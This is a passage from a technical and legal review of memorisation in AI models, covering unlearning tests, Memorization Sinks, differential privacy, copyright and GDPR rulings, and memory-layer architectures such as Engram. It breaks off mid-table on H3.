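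All three methods made the model worse. The curvature edit raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, by 20%. The model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original on tests of logical reasoning, and 93% to 99% on questions with the answer in an accompanying text. They fell to 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and to 66% to 74% on arithmetic-heavy tests. In one example, the edited model correctly set out a sum as 20 + 80 + 160 but answered 220.

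The edit reduced the model's accuracy most on rare facts. Its accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while its knowledge of countries' largest cities hardly changed. A clinic might want to remove rare facts about patients, but the method cannot distinguish them from rare facts about medicines. After the edit, the model still produced close copies of 23.8% of the quotations, and the experiment does not show whether further training would bring back the rest.

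### Images that survive their removal

The clearest evidence on whether removed data is really gone comes from image generators. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, a diffusion model. It creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt that has been converted into vectors. Some prompts make the model reproduce a training image almost exactly.

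Two earlier methods, NeMo and Wanda, try to find the weights responsible for memorised images and set them to zero. The model reproduced 98% of the memorised images from their original prompts before this pruning, 20% after NeMo and none after Wanda. The researchers then kept the pruned weights fixed and adjusted the prompt's vectors in 50 small steps, each bringing the output closer to the training image. This brought back 99% of the images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda.

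Enough adjustment could make the model produce almost any image, so the researchers ran the same search on images it had not memorised. The search reproduced almost none of them after 50 steps and needed over 500 to copy them reliably. The pruned weights must therefore have kept information about the memorised images. However, the search requires a copy of the image, so it shows that the image is still stored but doesn't give someone without a copy an easy way to obtain it.

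The researchers also found several signs that an image has no fixed location in the model. They searched for one image from 100 random starting points. Every search succeeded, and the results were spread widely across the space of possible prompts. Different prompt vectors for the same image produced activations that differed about as much as those for different images. In most layers, the weights Wanda selected for two prompt vectors overlapped by less than 60%. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda did remove the images, but it badly damaged the model's ability to generate others.

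A method that changes every weight did better. The researchers repeatedly searched for prompt vectors that brought back a memorised image, and trained the model to respond to them with a similar but different image. After five passes through the data, the same search recovered only 2% of the images, with no loss of image quality on a standard measure. In a later version of the model, it recovered 6%. The method failed when the researchers used LoRA to train only a small set of added weights.

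These results may not apply to language models, which have a different design and task, but they show how to test a claim of removal by searching for other inputs that bring the data back. Similarly, a language model that refuses to recite text can still store it, since researchers have recovered long passages from such models after fine-tuning.

### Training with removable neurons

If memorised text is hard to separate from everything else a model has learned, engineers could try to keep the two apart from the start by reserving some neurons for memorisation. In gradient masking, repeated texts can change only the reserved neurons, and all other texts can change only the general ones. Engineers then delete the reserved neurons after training.

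Ghosal and colleagues tried this and found two problems. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts, which also contain useful examples of language, so the model became worse overall. Deleting the reserved neurons then made it worse still. Although the two groups learned from different texts, both were active on every text, so the general neurons came to depend on the reserved ones. For example, if the right output is 10 and the reserved neurons supply 4, the general neurons learn to supply 6, and the output falls to 6 when the engineer deletes the reserved neurons.

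Ghosal and colleagues' method, Memorization Sinks, avoids both problems by controlling which neurons are active. In their main small experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are always active and learn from every text. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each text has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of this pool whenever the text appears, while the rest of the pool stays off. The engineer deletes the whole pool after training.

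Shared neurons tend to lose the wording they learn from one text as they train on others. Sink neurons are active on fewer texts, so they lose less. When the model trains on a text again, that text's sink neurons already predict much of the wording, so the shared neurons learn less of it. Each text also activates a different set of sink neurons, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular ones.

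In the small experiment, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text mixed with repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones.

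The remaining gap means the models still contained some information about the repeated stories, and Ghosal and colleagues leave tests against deliberate extraction to future work. The method also requires knowing which texts are copies of each other. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but not when half were. It is no use for a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Preventing memorisation without looking inside

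An engineer who can identify copies of a text can delete them before training. Deduplication requires no knowledge of the model, and duplicates are probably the main cause of memorisation. Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. Kowalczuk and colleagues had to use an old image generator partly because newer ones, trained on more carefully deduplicated data, memorise less.

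But repetition can also be useful. Ghosal and colleagues chose a setting in which a model benefits from seeing a small collection of stories several times. In the model with 360 million weights, Memorization Sinks gave better predictions on new stories than deduplication. A hospital with only a few thousand letters to train on could face the same choice. Deduplication also doesn't protect every rare text. The Pythia models memorised some passages with five copies or fewer, and a letter that appears only once in the data has no duplicates to remove.

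Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any text, including one that appears only once. It compares training on a dataset *D* with training on *D*′, which is the same except for one text. For any set *S* of possible trained models,

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference any one text can make. To limit that difference, the training software computes the gradient for each text separately and shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise before changing the weights. The shortening keeps any text from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

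The guarantee covers every attack, including one by someone who can read all the weights. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can detect at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%, of members. Someone who starts with a 10% suspicion that a letter was in the training data can raise it to at most 45% by studying the model.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it had trained entirely in this way, with ε at 2 or less. Google found no memorised text when it gave the model 50 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models of a similar size from roughly five years earlier. Training also becomes more expensive, because each step needs a much larger batch of texts to reduce the harm done by the noise.

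VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If information about a patient appears in three sequences, ε can rise to 6 for that patient, and e⁶ is about 400, which guarantees very little. Deduplication is therefore still necessary. If the sensitive letters appear only in a clinic's own data, the clinic can start from an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes the model on them.

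## Whether weights count as copies or personal data in law

A developer's duty to remove memorised text depends partly on whether the law treats the model's weights as containing it. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn ...", and described a model as large strings of numbers that software interprets. In the same year, Google told the office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model. Liu and colleagues quote both statements and contrast them with the long passages that researchers have since extracted.

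Both statements are true if a copy has to be a file that someone can open. A. Feder Cooper, lead author of several extraction studies discussed earlier, and the law professor James Grimmelmann reject that definition in *The Files Are in the Computer*. They argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it under US copyright law, whether or not it ever outputs the work.

Arithmetic supports their view of the facts. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier, a 300-token song lyric carries about 900 bits. A user who types only the song's title supplies a small fraction of that. If the model then writes out the lyric without searching the web, the rest must come from the weights. This does not settle whether the law should call it a copy, and courts in London and Munich reached different results a week apart in November 2025.

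### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on these lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the text of each song, without web search, and got recognisable but partly altered lyrics. The Munich regional court (LG München I) explains its decision in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

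OpenAI argued that its models contain only relationships between tokens, learned from the whole dataset, and that the probabilities behind a lyric don't exist until a user enters a prompt. GEMA replied that the same prompt always produces the same probabilities, because training has fixed the weights. These probabilities are activations, so OpenAI was right that they don't exist before the prompt. But the weights and the prompt determine them, so their absence from the stored model does not show that the lyric is absent.

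The court compared the outputs with the original lyrics and ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex. OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs. To show how a user can do this, it wrote a riddle of 13 questions whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The questions included what six times six is and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper in 2014. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA, because GEMA's own questions were simple and did not steer the model word by word.

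Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages included in the prompt. It succeeded equally often on 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others, so its success was not evidence of memorisation. GEMA's evidence is much stronger because its questions did not contain the lyrics.

The evidence is less clear about how much of each lyric the models contained. The court wrote that training had transferred the lyrics completely into the parameters, although the outputs contained changes. GEMA attributed the changes to random token selection, but an altered output cannot show whether the model contains the missing words. The order applies either way because it prohibits copying the lyrics in whole or in part.

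### Why the court called the weights a reproduction

German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with technical help. The EU directive behind this rule covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court therefore considered it irrelevant that a model holds a lyric as probabilities.

It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is legally a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG image that scatters information across the file. By the same logic, showing that the weights contain a copy of "Atemlos" doesn't require identifying a separate block that holds it.

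Some legal commentators had argued for such a requirement, citing a case in which the EU Court of Justice refused copyright protection for the taste of a spreadable cheese because nobody could identify the taste precisely and objectively. The Munich judges found nothing in that case to limit what counts as a reproduction of an identifiable work.

The court also noted that researchers don't fully understand what each layer of a neural network does, and held that it could decide the copyright question without settling how memorisation works. GEMA therefore won using ordinary questions and a copy of the lyrics, without any evidence from neurons, attention heads or weights.

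The lyrics were perceptible because anyone using the chatbot could read them on a screen. The court added that a reproduction can exist even if recovering it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters, though it cited a legal commentary to the contrary. This could matter for books that a model has memorised but almost never outputs. The court did not have to decide such a case, since simple prompts had produced the lyrics.

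OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and other information. The court divided the process into assembling the training data, training the model and using it. It accepted that the exception covers copies made to assemble the data, because they only prepare for the analysis. It did not extend the exception to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there is not preparation for analysis and affects the songwriter's interest in selling the work. On this reasoning, a training run that lawfully learns grammar can still break the law by memorising a song.

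### An image generator in London

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped much of its case before the judgment. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty gave up its claim about training because it lacked a link to the United Kingdom, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country.

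The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" under the relevant law can be intangible, so a set of weights could qualify. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she also found evidence that Stability had trained the model on Getty's works, and held that downloading the weights in the UK counted as importing them.

Getty based its claim on how Stability had made the weights, and did not claim that the model stored its photographs. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty said making the weights would have infringed copyright if done in the UK. The judge rejected this argument. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), she accepted that exposure to the photographs alters the weights during training, but found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". She described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features.

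The London court found that none of Getty's photographs were stored in model weights, while the Munich court found that nine lyrics were. These findings are compatible because GEMA proved that a model could reproduce particular works, and Getty did not try to prove this. Training on a photograph changes the weights, but that change alone does not show that the model has memorised the photograph.

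The London judgment also does not establish that Stable Diffusion contains no training images. In the experiments described earlier, researchers recovered memorised images from an early version of the model, even after pruning. Since an intangible article can be an infringing copy, an owner who proved that the model had memorised a specific photograph might have a stronger case than Getty did.

### Appeals and a second Munich ruling

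Neither decision is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the German case as pending before Munich's higher regional court at the start of September 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed an appeal in the British case as pending in May.

In July 2026, the Munich regional court extended its approach to music, ordering Suno, an American company with an AI music generator, to stop storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth "in the form of parameters" in Germany (LG München I, 2026). The court noted that Suno's model does not contain the original audio files as such, but that servers in Germany hold the model for users there. CMS reports that the court again found that storage in the model infringes the reproduction right, and that this judgment is not final either.

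GEMA's evidence against Suno took more effort to produce. Its staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and style but gave no instructions about melody or harmony, so those had to come largely from the model. They made 176 identical requests for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan", and 4 to 14 for each of the other songs. GEMA says it chose the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. Picking the best of 176 attempts makes a chance resemblance more likely. Making a similar number of requests for songs released after training would show how much more likely it becomes.

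The EU Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the directive that the Munich court applied. In *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, Reed Smith expected the EU court to rule in September 2026 in *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its chatbot. A ruling on what counts as a reproduction would bind the German courts.

### Outputs as evidence in the United States

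American courts have asked mainly whether training is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues discuss two 2025 decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

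In *Bartz*, the judge assumed that the trained models kept compressed copies of the books and still found the training to be fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies. Proving that the models stored the books would therefore not have been enough to win on training, whereas the Munich court treated the stored lyrics themselves as an infringement.

In *Kadrey*, the judge found that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them. But the later test described above showed that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorised *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. A court that looks only at outputs can therefore miss much of what a model has stored.

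Liu and colleagues argue that their fine-tuning results undermine these rulings because the courts relied on companies' measures to prevent infringing outputs. The long passages they recovered show that such measures can fail, but they don't show what ordinary customers receive, which matters when a court assesses harm to the book's market.

The Munich court took a less favourable view of fair use than the American judges. In the Suno case, it applied US law to the copying done in the United States and rejected the defence, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), but its ruling does not bind American courts.

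### Whether a model contains personal data

Copyright protects the wording of a text, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A model could therefore hold personal data, such as a name and a diagnosis, without being able to reproduce a sentence of the original.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model splits text into tokens and keeps only abstract relationships between them, which do not identify anyone. It acknowledged extraction attacks but thought they usually require disproportionate effort. On this view, people can demand that data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs be corrected or deleted, but they have no such rights over the model itself. Training on personal data must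 still comply with the GDPR.

The argument from tokens is weak. The individual letters in a text file don't identify anyone either, but a reader can recover their order, and the same is true of tokens if a model reliably completes a patient's phone number. The authority's point about effort is stronger, because the GDPR considers only the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. But how much effort extraction takes depends on the model and the data.

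The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took a case-by-case approach in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about people in the training set from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion guides national authorities but is not a court ruling.

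### What a developer would need to prove

Under the board's approach, a developer has to document how it chose and filtered the training data, what it did to protect privacy, and how the model held up against known attacks, including extraction and membership inference. It would not be enough for the model to refuse to answer questions about patients, especially if it is an open-weight model that anyone can fine-tune.

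Even a test that recovers no records leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a hospital tries to extract 10,000 randomly chosen patient records from its model and fails every time. If the true share of extractable records were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.03%, so the hospital can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. But in a training set with a million patients, 0.03% is still 300 people, and the calculation covers only the attack that the hospital tried. Differential privacy would give a guarantee against all attacks, with the drawback described earlier.

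Comparing with unseen text, as described earlier, would make the test more sensitive, but a regulator would still have to decide how much of the memorised data anyone could realistically recover.

### What erasure could mean

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A filter that blocks the data may be enough if the data is only in a chatbot's outputs, as the Hamburg authority's position implies, but a filter does not remove data that the weights contain.

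OpenAI told the Munich court that it could not completely prevent outputs that match training data because current research offers no way to make a model unlearn specific content. If that is true, and a court or regulator finds that the weights hold personal data, OpenAI could probably erase the data only by retraining or deleting the model. The European Data Protection Board says that authorities may order a developer to delete unlawfully processed training data and, where proportionate, the model itself.

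Editing the weights could be a less drastic option, but none of the unlearning methods described earlier has passed all three tests for a single person's records in a large language model. Even retraining would not remove the data from copies of an open-weight model that others had already downloaded.

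## Memory layers as a design

Erasing a patient's data would be easier if a model kept memorised data in a separate component. Several architectures now have such a component, although their designers added it to make models better or more efficient. These architectures also offer a direct test of whether understanding transformers leads to better ones, because a designer who accepted Geva and colleagues' account of feed-forward layers as memories might well decide to build a dedicated memory.

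For an internal finding to have guided a design, three things need to be true:

1. The finding came before the design.
2. The designers relied on it when they decided what to build.
3. An ablation, which removes that one element and keeps everything else the same, shows that the element accounts for the gain.

A finding that fails either of the first two conditions may still correctly explain why the design works, but people came up with the design without it. The ablation is needed because a new component usually brings other changes, such as extra weights, that could produce the gain on their own.

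### A million slots from two short lists

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced a feed-forward layer with a much larger memory that reads only a few of its slots for each token. The difficulty is finding the right slots. With a million keys of 512 numbers each, comparing a query with every key takes 512 million multiplications per token. Their solution was to build each key from two halves:

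1. Convert the token's vector into a query of 512 numbers, and cut it into two halves of 256.
2. Compare the first half with a list of 1,000 half-keys, and the second half with another list of 1,000. This takes 2,000 × 256 = 512,000 multiplications.
3. Keep the 32 best matches from each list, which form 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs. Add the two scores in each pair, and keep the 32 pairs with the highest totals.
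4. Turn those totals into proportions with a softmax, and mix the values of the 32 slots accordingly.

Each pair of half-keys addresses one slot, so two lists of 1,000 half-keys cover 1 million slots, with about a thousandth of the multiplications needed to score a full key for every slot. Keeping only the 32 highest-scoring half-keys from each list never misses a slot that belongs in the top 32. If a half-key ranks 33rd or lower, each of the top 32 half-keys in its list scores higher when paired with the same partner, so no slot that uses it can be in the top 32.

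On news text, a 12-layer model had a perplexity of 15.6 with one such memory and 17.7 without it. A 24-layer model without a memory scored 16.0 and ran at about half the speed. The model with the memory has more weights than the 24-layer model, because the memory's values alone add about 268 million, while the 12 extra layers add about 151 million.

Lample and colleagues wanted to add weights to a model with little extra computation. They noticed that their layer resembled a very wide feed-forward layer that uses few of its cells at a time, but they had not studied what feed-forward layers learn. Geva and colleagues published their findings the following year, so those findings cannot have guided this design. This makes the design a hard case for the 2020 claim, because it resembles the findings more than any other architecture does.

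Lample and colleagues used one internal measurement, the share of memory slots that the model ever read. In a memory with a million slots, this was only 25.8%. Normalising the queries raised this share to 80.3% and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0. The measurement helped them check the design without needing to know what any slot contained. They also tried the memory at every layer of a six-layer model and found that it worked best at layers 4 and 5 and worst at layer 1.

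### Meta's larger version

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta enlarged the design in *Memory Layers at Scale* (December 2024). They replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one pool of slots. The table compares versions of a model with 1.3 billion weights on two sets of factual questions. PEER, an earlier design, uses the same kind of lookup but retrieves small pieces of a feed-forward layer.

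| Model | Total weights | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| Memory layers | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |

At about the same computation and size, the memory layers clearly beat the mixture of experts on these questions, though PEER came close. With 64 million slots, the model scored 62.1 on TriviaQA, nearly matching the 64.0 of a Llama 2 model trained with ten times as much computation. In a model with 8 billion weights, memory layers raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.7 to 63.0, but lowered the score on one of two programming tests from 44.2 to 42.2. Using too many memory layers also hurt performance, and replacing six feed-forward layers gave the same overall loss as replacing one.

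Berges and colleagues started from the observation that language models have to learn many simple associations, such as celebrities' birthdays and capital cities, which suit a lookup table. This observation is about the task rather than transformer internals, and they do not cite the study by Geva and colleagues. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) cites that study for the idea that feed-forward layers memorise world knowledge, but names the 2019 product-key layer as the foundation of its design. The citation therefore shows only that its designers knew of the finding.

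### Engram

Engram, which researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, is a better candidate for a design guided by a finding about model internals. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) begins with a 2024 experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, which translated a model's vectors at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. In layers 1 and 2, the vector represented a country in the United Kingdom. By layers 4 and 5 it represented a royal title, and only in layer 6 did it represent Diana herself. Cheng and colleagues argue that the model wastes these layers on rebuilding something it could look up in one step.

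Engram looks up short sequences of tokens:

1. Merge variants of the same token, such as "Apple" and "apple".
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three. Eight fixed formulas, called hash functions, convert each sequence into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables.
3. Fetch these 16 rows and join them into one vector **e**.
4. Compute a gate between 0 and 1 from **e** and the current residual stream **h**, and add the result to the stream.

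Leaving out a small smoothing step, the calculation in step 4 is

gate = σ(normalise(**h**) · normalise(*W*ₖ**e**) / √*d*)

output = gate × *W*ᵥ**e**

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are trained matrices. The rows depend only on the tokens, so the phrase "Princess of Wales" always fetches the same ones. The gate depends on the context, and it can shut out a row that does not fit.

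Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture of experts at equal size and computation. Both models have 26.7 billion weights, use 3.8 billion of them for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's tables, which hold 5.7 billion weights, the team cut the selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55. They placed the lookups in layers 2 and 15 of 30.

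| Test | Mixture of experts | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about mostly obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The gains are consistent but come from one large model of each kind, so random variation in training may account for some of them. Experiments with smaller models at two levels of computation support the result, as the loss was lowest when the tables made up 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any given token.

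### What accounts for the gain

The finding about Diana came before Engram, and Cheng and colleagues cite it as a reason for putting a lookup early in the network. They tested this placement in a 12-layer model that had a loss of 1.808 without a memory. A single memory worked best in layer 2, where it lowered the loss to 1.770, and helped less as they moved it deeper. We would expect this if the lookup replaces some of the computation in the early layers.

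But trying every layer would have led to layer 2 anyway, just as Lample and colleagues found their best layer by trial. Tables of word sequences are also much older than the finding. When the researchers removed other parts of Engram one at a time, the largest losses came from removing the gate, the merging of token variants, and the separate gates for the four branches of this model's residual stream. None of these parts follows from the example of Diana. The example gave the designers a motive and a correct prediction, but the ablations do not show that the design depended on it.

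Product-key memory worked best near the top of a small model, while Engram works best near the bottom. This is probably because a product-key lookup needs a query that the model has already processed, whereas Engram's lookup uses tokens, which are available from the start.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed the trained Engram model with the logit lens and found that its early layers were closer to the final prediction than those of the mixture-of-experts model. The vectors in Engram's layer 5 most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model. They conclude that the lookup makes the network effectively deeper, which would explain why reasoning improved more than factual recall. They proposed this explanation after designing the model, and it rests on similarities between layers.

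With its tables switched off, the trained model kept 81% to 93% of its performance on reading comprehension but only 29% on TriviaQA, which implies a fall from 50.7 to about 15. Yet the tables raised the TriviaQA score by only about 2 points, since the equally large model trained without them scored 48.8. Training evidently puts facts in the tables when they exist and stores most of those facts elsewhere when they don't. Measuring how much a component adds therefore requires a comparison with a model trained without it, because switching it off only shows how much the trained model depends on it.

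Lookup may also be the wrong explanation in other settings. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) adapts Engram to a model that generates images piece by piece. In that model, the gated side path mattered more than the table's learned contents, which added only a small refinement. The result may not apply to text, where the tables clearly hold facts. *Lngram* (2026) keeps the tables but forms their addresses from the model's internal representations instead of the tokens, and reports better average performance in language models.

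### A released model, and a finding that did guide a design

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with Engram layers, on 10 September 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also describes a new overall layout and a new kind of attention, so readers cannot tell from the model's general scores what Engram contributes. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the model's Engram tables to zero lowers its PopQA score from 52.4 to about 15.6. The answers remain well formed, but the facts in them are wrong. The paper also studies Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar layer.

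DeepSeek's Engram tables take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files, so operators have good reason to store the numbers less precisely. In recommender systems, which use similar tables, engineers usually keep the most frequently read rows precise. Chen and colleagues recorded the gates on 4,000 PopQA questions and found that Engram needs the opposite rule. The gate multiplies any rounding error in a row, and it is larger for rare names, so errors in those names do the most damage. In "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", for example, the gate was 0.035 at "The" but 0.20 to 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

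They also found that a rough copy of the table, with about one bit per number, gives almost the same gates as the original. Their method reads the rough copy first, computes the gates, and fetches more precise data only for the lookups with the largest gates. They compared this with choosing lookups by their rows' average gate, at random, or by how often the model reads the row. For the same number of bits read, choosing by the current gate gave the best PopQA score in all 36 comparisons. Reading an average of 1.5 bits per number lowered the score by about one point.

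This method meets all three conditions and beats a standard rule that requires no knowledge of the model's internals. But it improves the storage of an existing architecture rather than producing a new one. The finding was also unusually easy to make because the gate is a single number whose purpose the designers had chosen, unlike an ordinary memory cell.

### Correct patterns that the model suppresses

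In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues read 100 random cases in which the last layer had changed the top prediction, possibly by ruling out the leading word. The new word was distant in meaning in 66 cases, as when "people" became "same", and related in 34, as when "later" became "earlier". They suggested that such cases might guide the design of new architectures.

They did not report how often the change made the prediction worse. A designer would need to know this, because suppression is often right. For example, a cell that favours "while" after "for a" should be suppressed if the text so far is "She used to work for a". A new architecture would have to prevent harmful suppression without losing the useful kind.

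None of the memory designs discussed here came from studying such cases. Engram's gate does suppress retrieved content, but Cheng and colleagues included it to handle phrases that share a row or have several meanings. Layer-contrasting decoding is more closely related, though it changes only how the software picks the next word. It subtracts an early layer's scores from the final ones, which strengthens whatever the later layers added. If a later layer had wrongly suppressed a correct early prediction, this subtraction would lower that prediction's score further.

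### Clearing a separate memory

*Memorizing Transformers* (2022) describes a model that saves representations of earlier text in an external memory and looks them up later. The paper notes that this memory, unlike the weights, is easy to clear. Engram's tables are weights, but their fixed addresses offer some of that convenience. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, when a surname and first name are one token each, the pair fetches eight rows in each of two layers. An engineer could calculate which rows these are and set them to zero.

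But other phrases use the same rows. The model distinguishes 99,092 kinds of token, which can form about 9.8 billion pairs. If its 48 tables are equally large, each has roughly 16.5 million rows, so about 600 possible pairs share each row. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, and two phrases that share one row seldom share all eight. Clearing the rows would still slightly damage the information the model stores about other people. A product-key memory is harder to clear selectively, because the slots it reads depend on the whole context, not just on a name.

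The rest of the network may also have learned the information. Even without its tables, DeepSeek's model answers some PopQA questions, and a memorised letter is much longer than the four tokens that a single lookup can cover. As with removable neurons, the engineer would have to show that nobody can recover the letter from what remains. The experiments by Cheng, Chen and their colleagues switched off entire tables, so they did not test whether clearing a few rows can remove one person's data.

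Fixed addresses also create a new risk for users. The row numbers depend only on the prompt, so someone who had the model's files and saw which rows a server fetched could reconstruct the prompt token by token, as they could from stolen hidden states, but would lose details such as capital letters. Operators who keep the tables outside the graphics processor's memory to save space would need to protect any record of these lookups too.

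## Attention redesigned after its behaviour was measured

Memory layers change the feed-forward part of a transformer. Two other lines of work changed attention, following published findings about what it does in trained models. The same three conditions apply to them: the finding came first, the designers relied on it, and an ablation shows that it accounts for the gain.

### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

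Some attention heads help a model to continue a sequence it has already seen. If "A B" occurs in a text and A comes up again, they make B more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce this effect. Take the text "Maya Lindt wrote to Tom. Maya", with each word as one token:

1. At every token, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current residual stream. The vector at "Lindt" now also contains the information that the previous token was "Maya".
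2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Maya". This query matches keys that contain "the previous token was Maya", so the head puts most of its weight on "Lindt".
3. The head copies the identity of "Lindt" to the current position, which raises the score of "Lindt" as the next word.

The second head depends on the first, so induction heads appear in models with two layers but not in models with one. Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot have memorised in training.

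The researchers suggest that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. Early in training, the heads formed just as this ability improved sharply, and changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with feed-forward layers, the evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on an artificial prediction task. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, while switching off the same number of random heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

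### From induction heads to H3

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token. In 2022, they still predicted language noticeably worse than transformers.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to investigate why state space models did worse than attention at language modelling. They gave small models two tests. In the induction test, a special symbol occurs twice, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The older state space layers did badly, so the researchers designed a new one, H3, to pass both tests.

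H3 has a short memory that holds the last few tokens in order, so the layer can identify the previous token, much as the first of the two heads does. When "2" comes right after "a", a multiplication passes it to a longer memory. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication outputs the "2". The table shows percentage accuracy on the tests and perplexity on web text for 12-layer models.

| Layer | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
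|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

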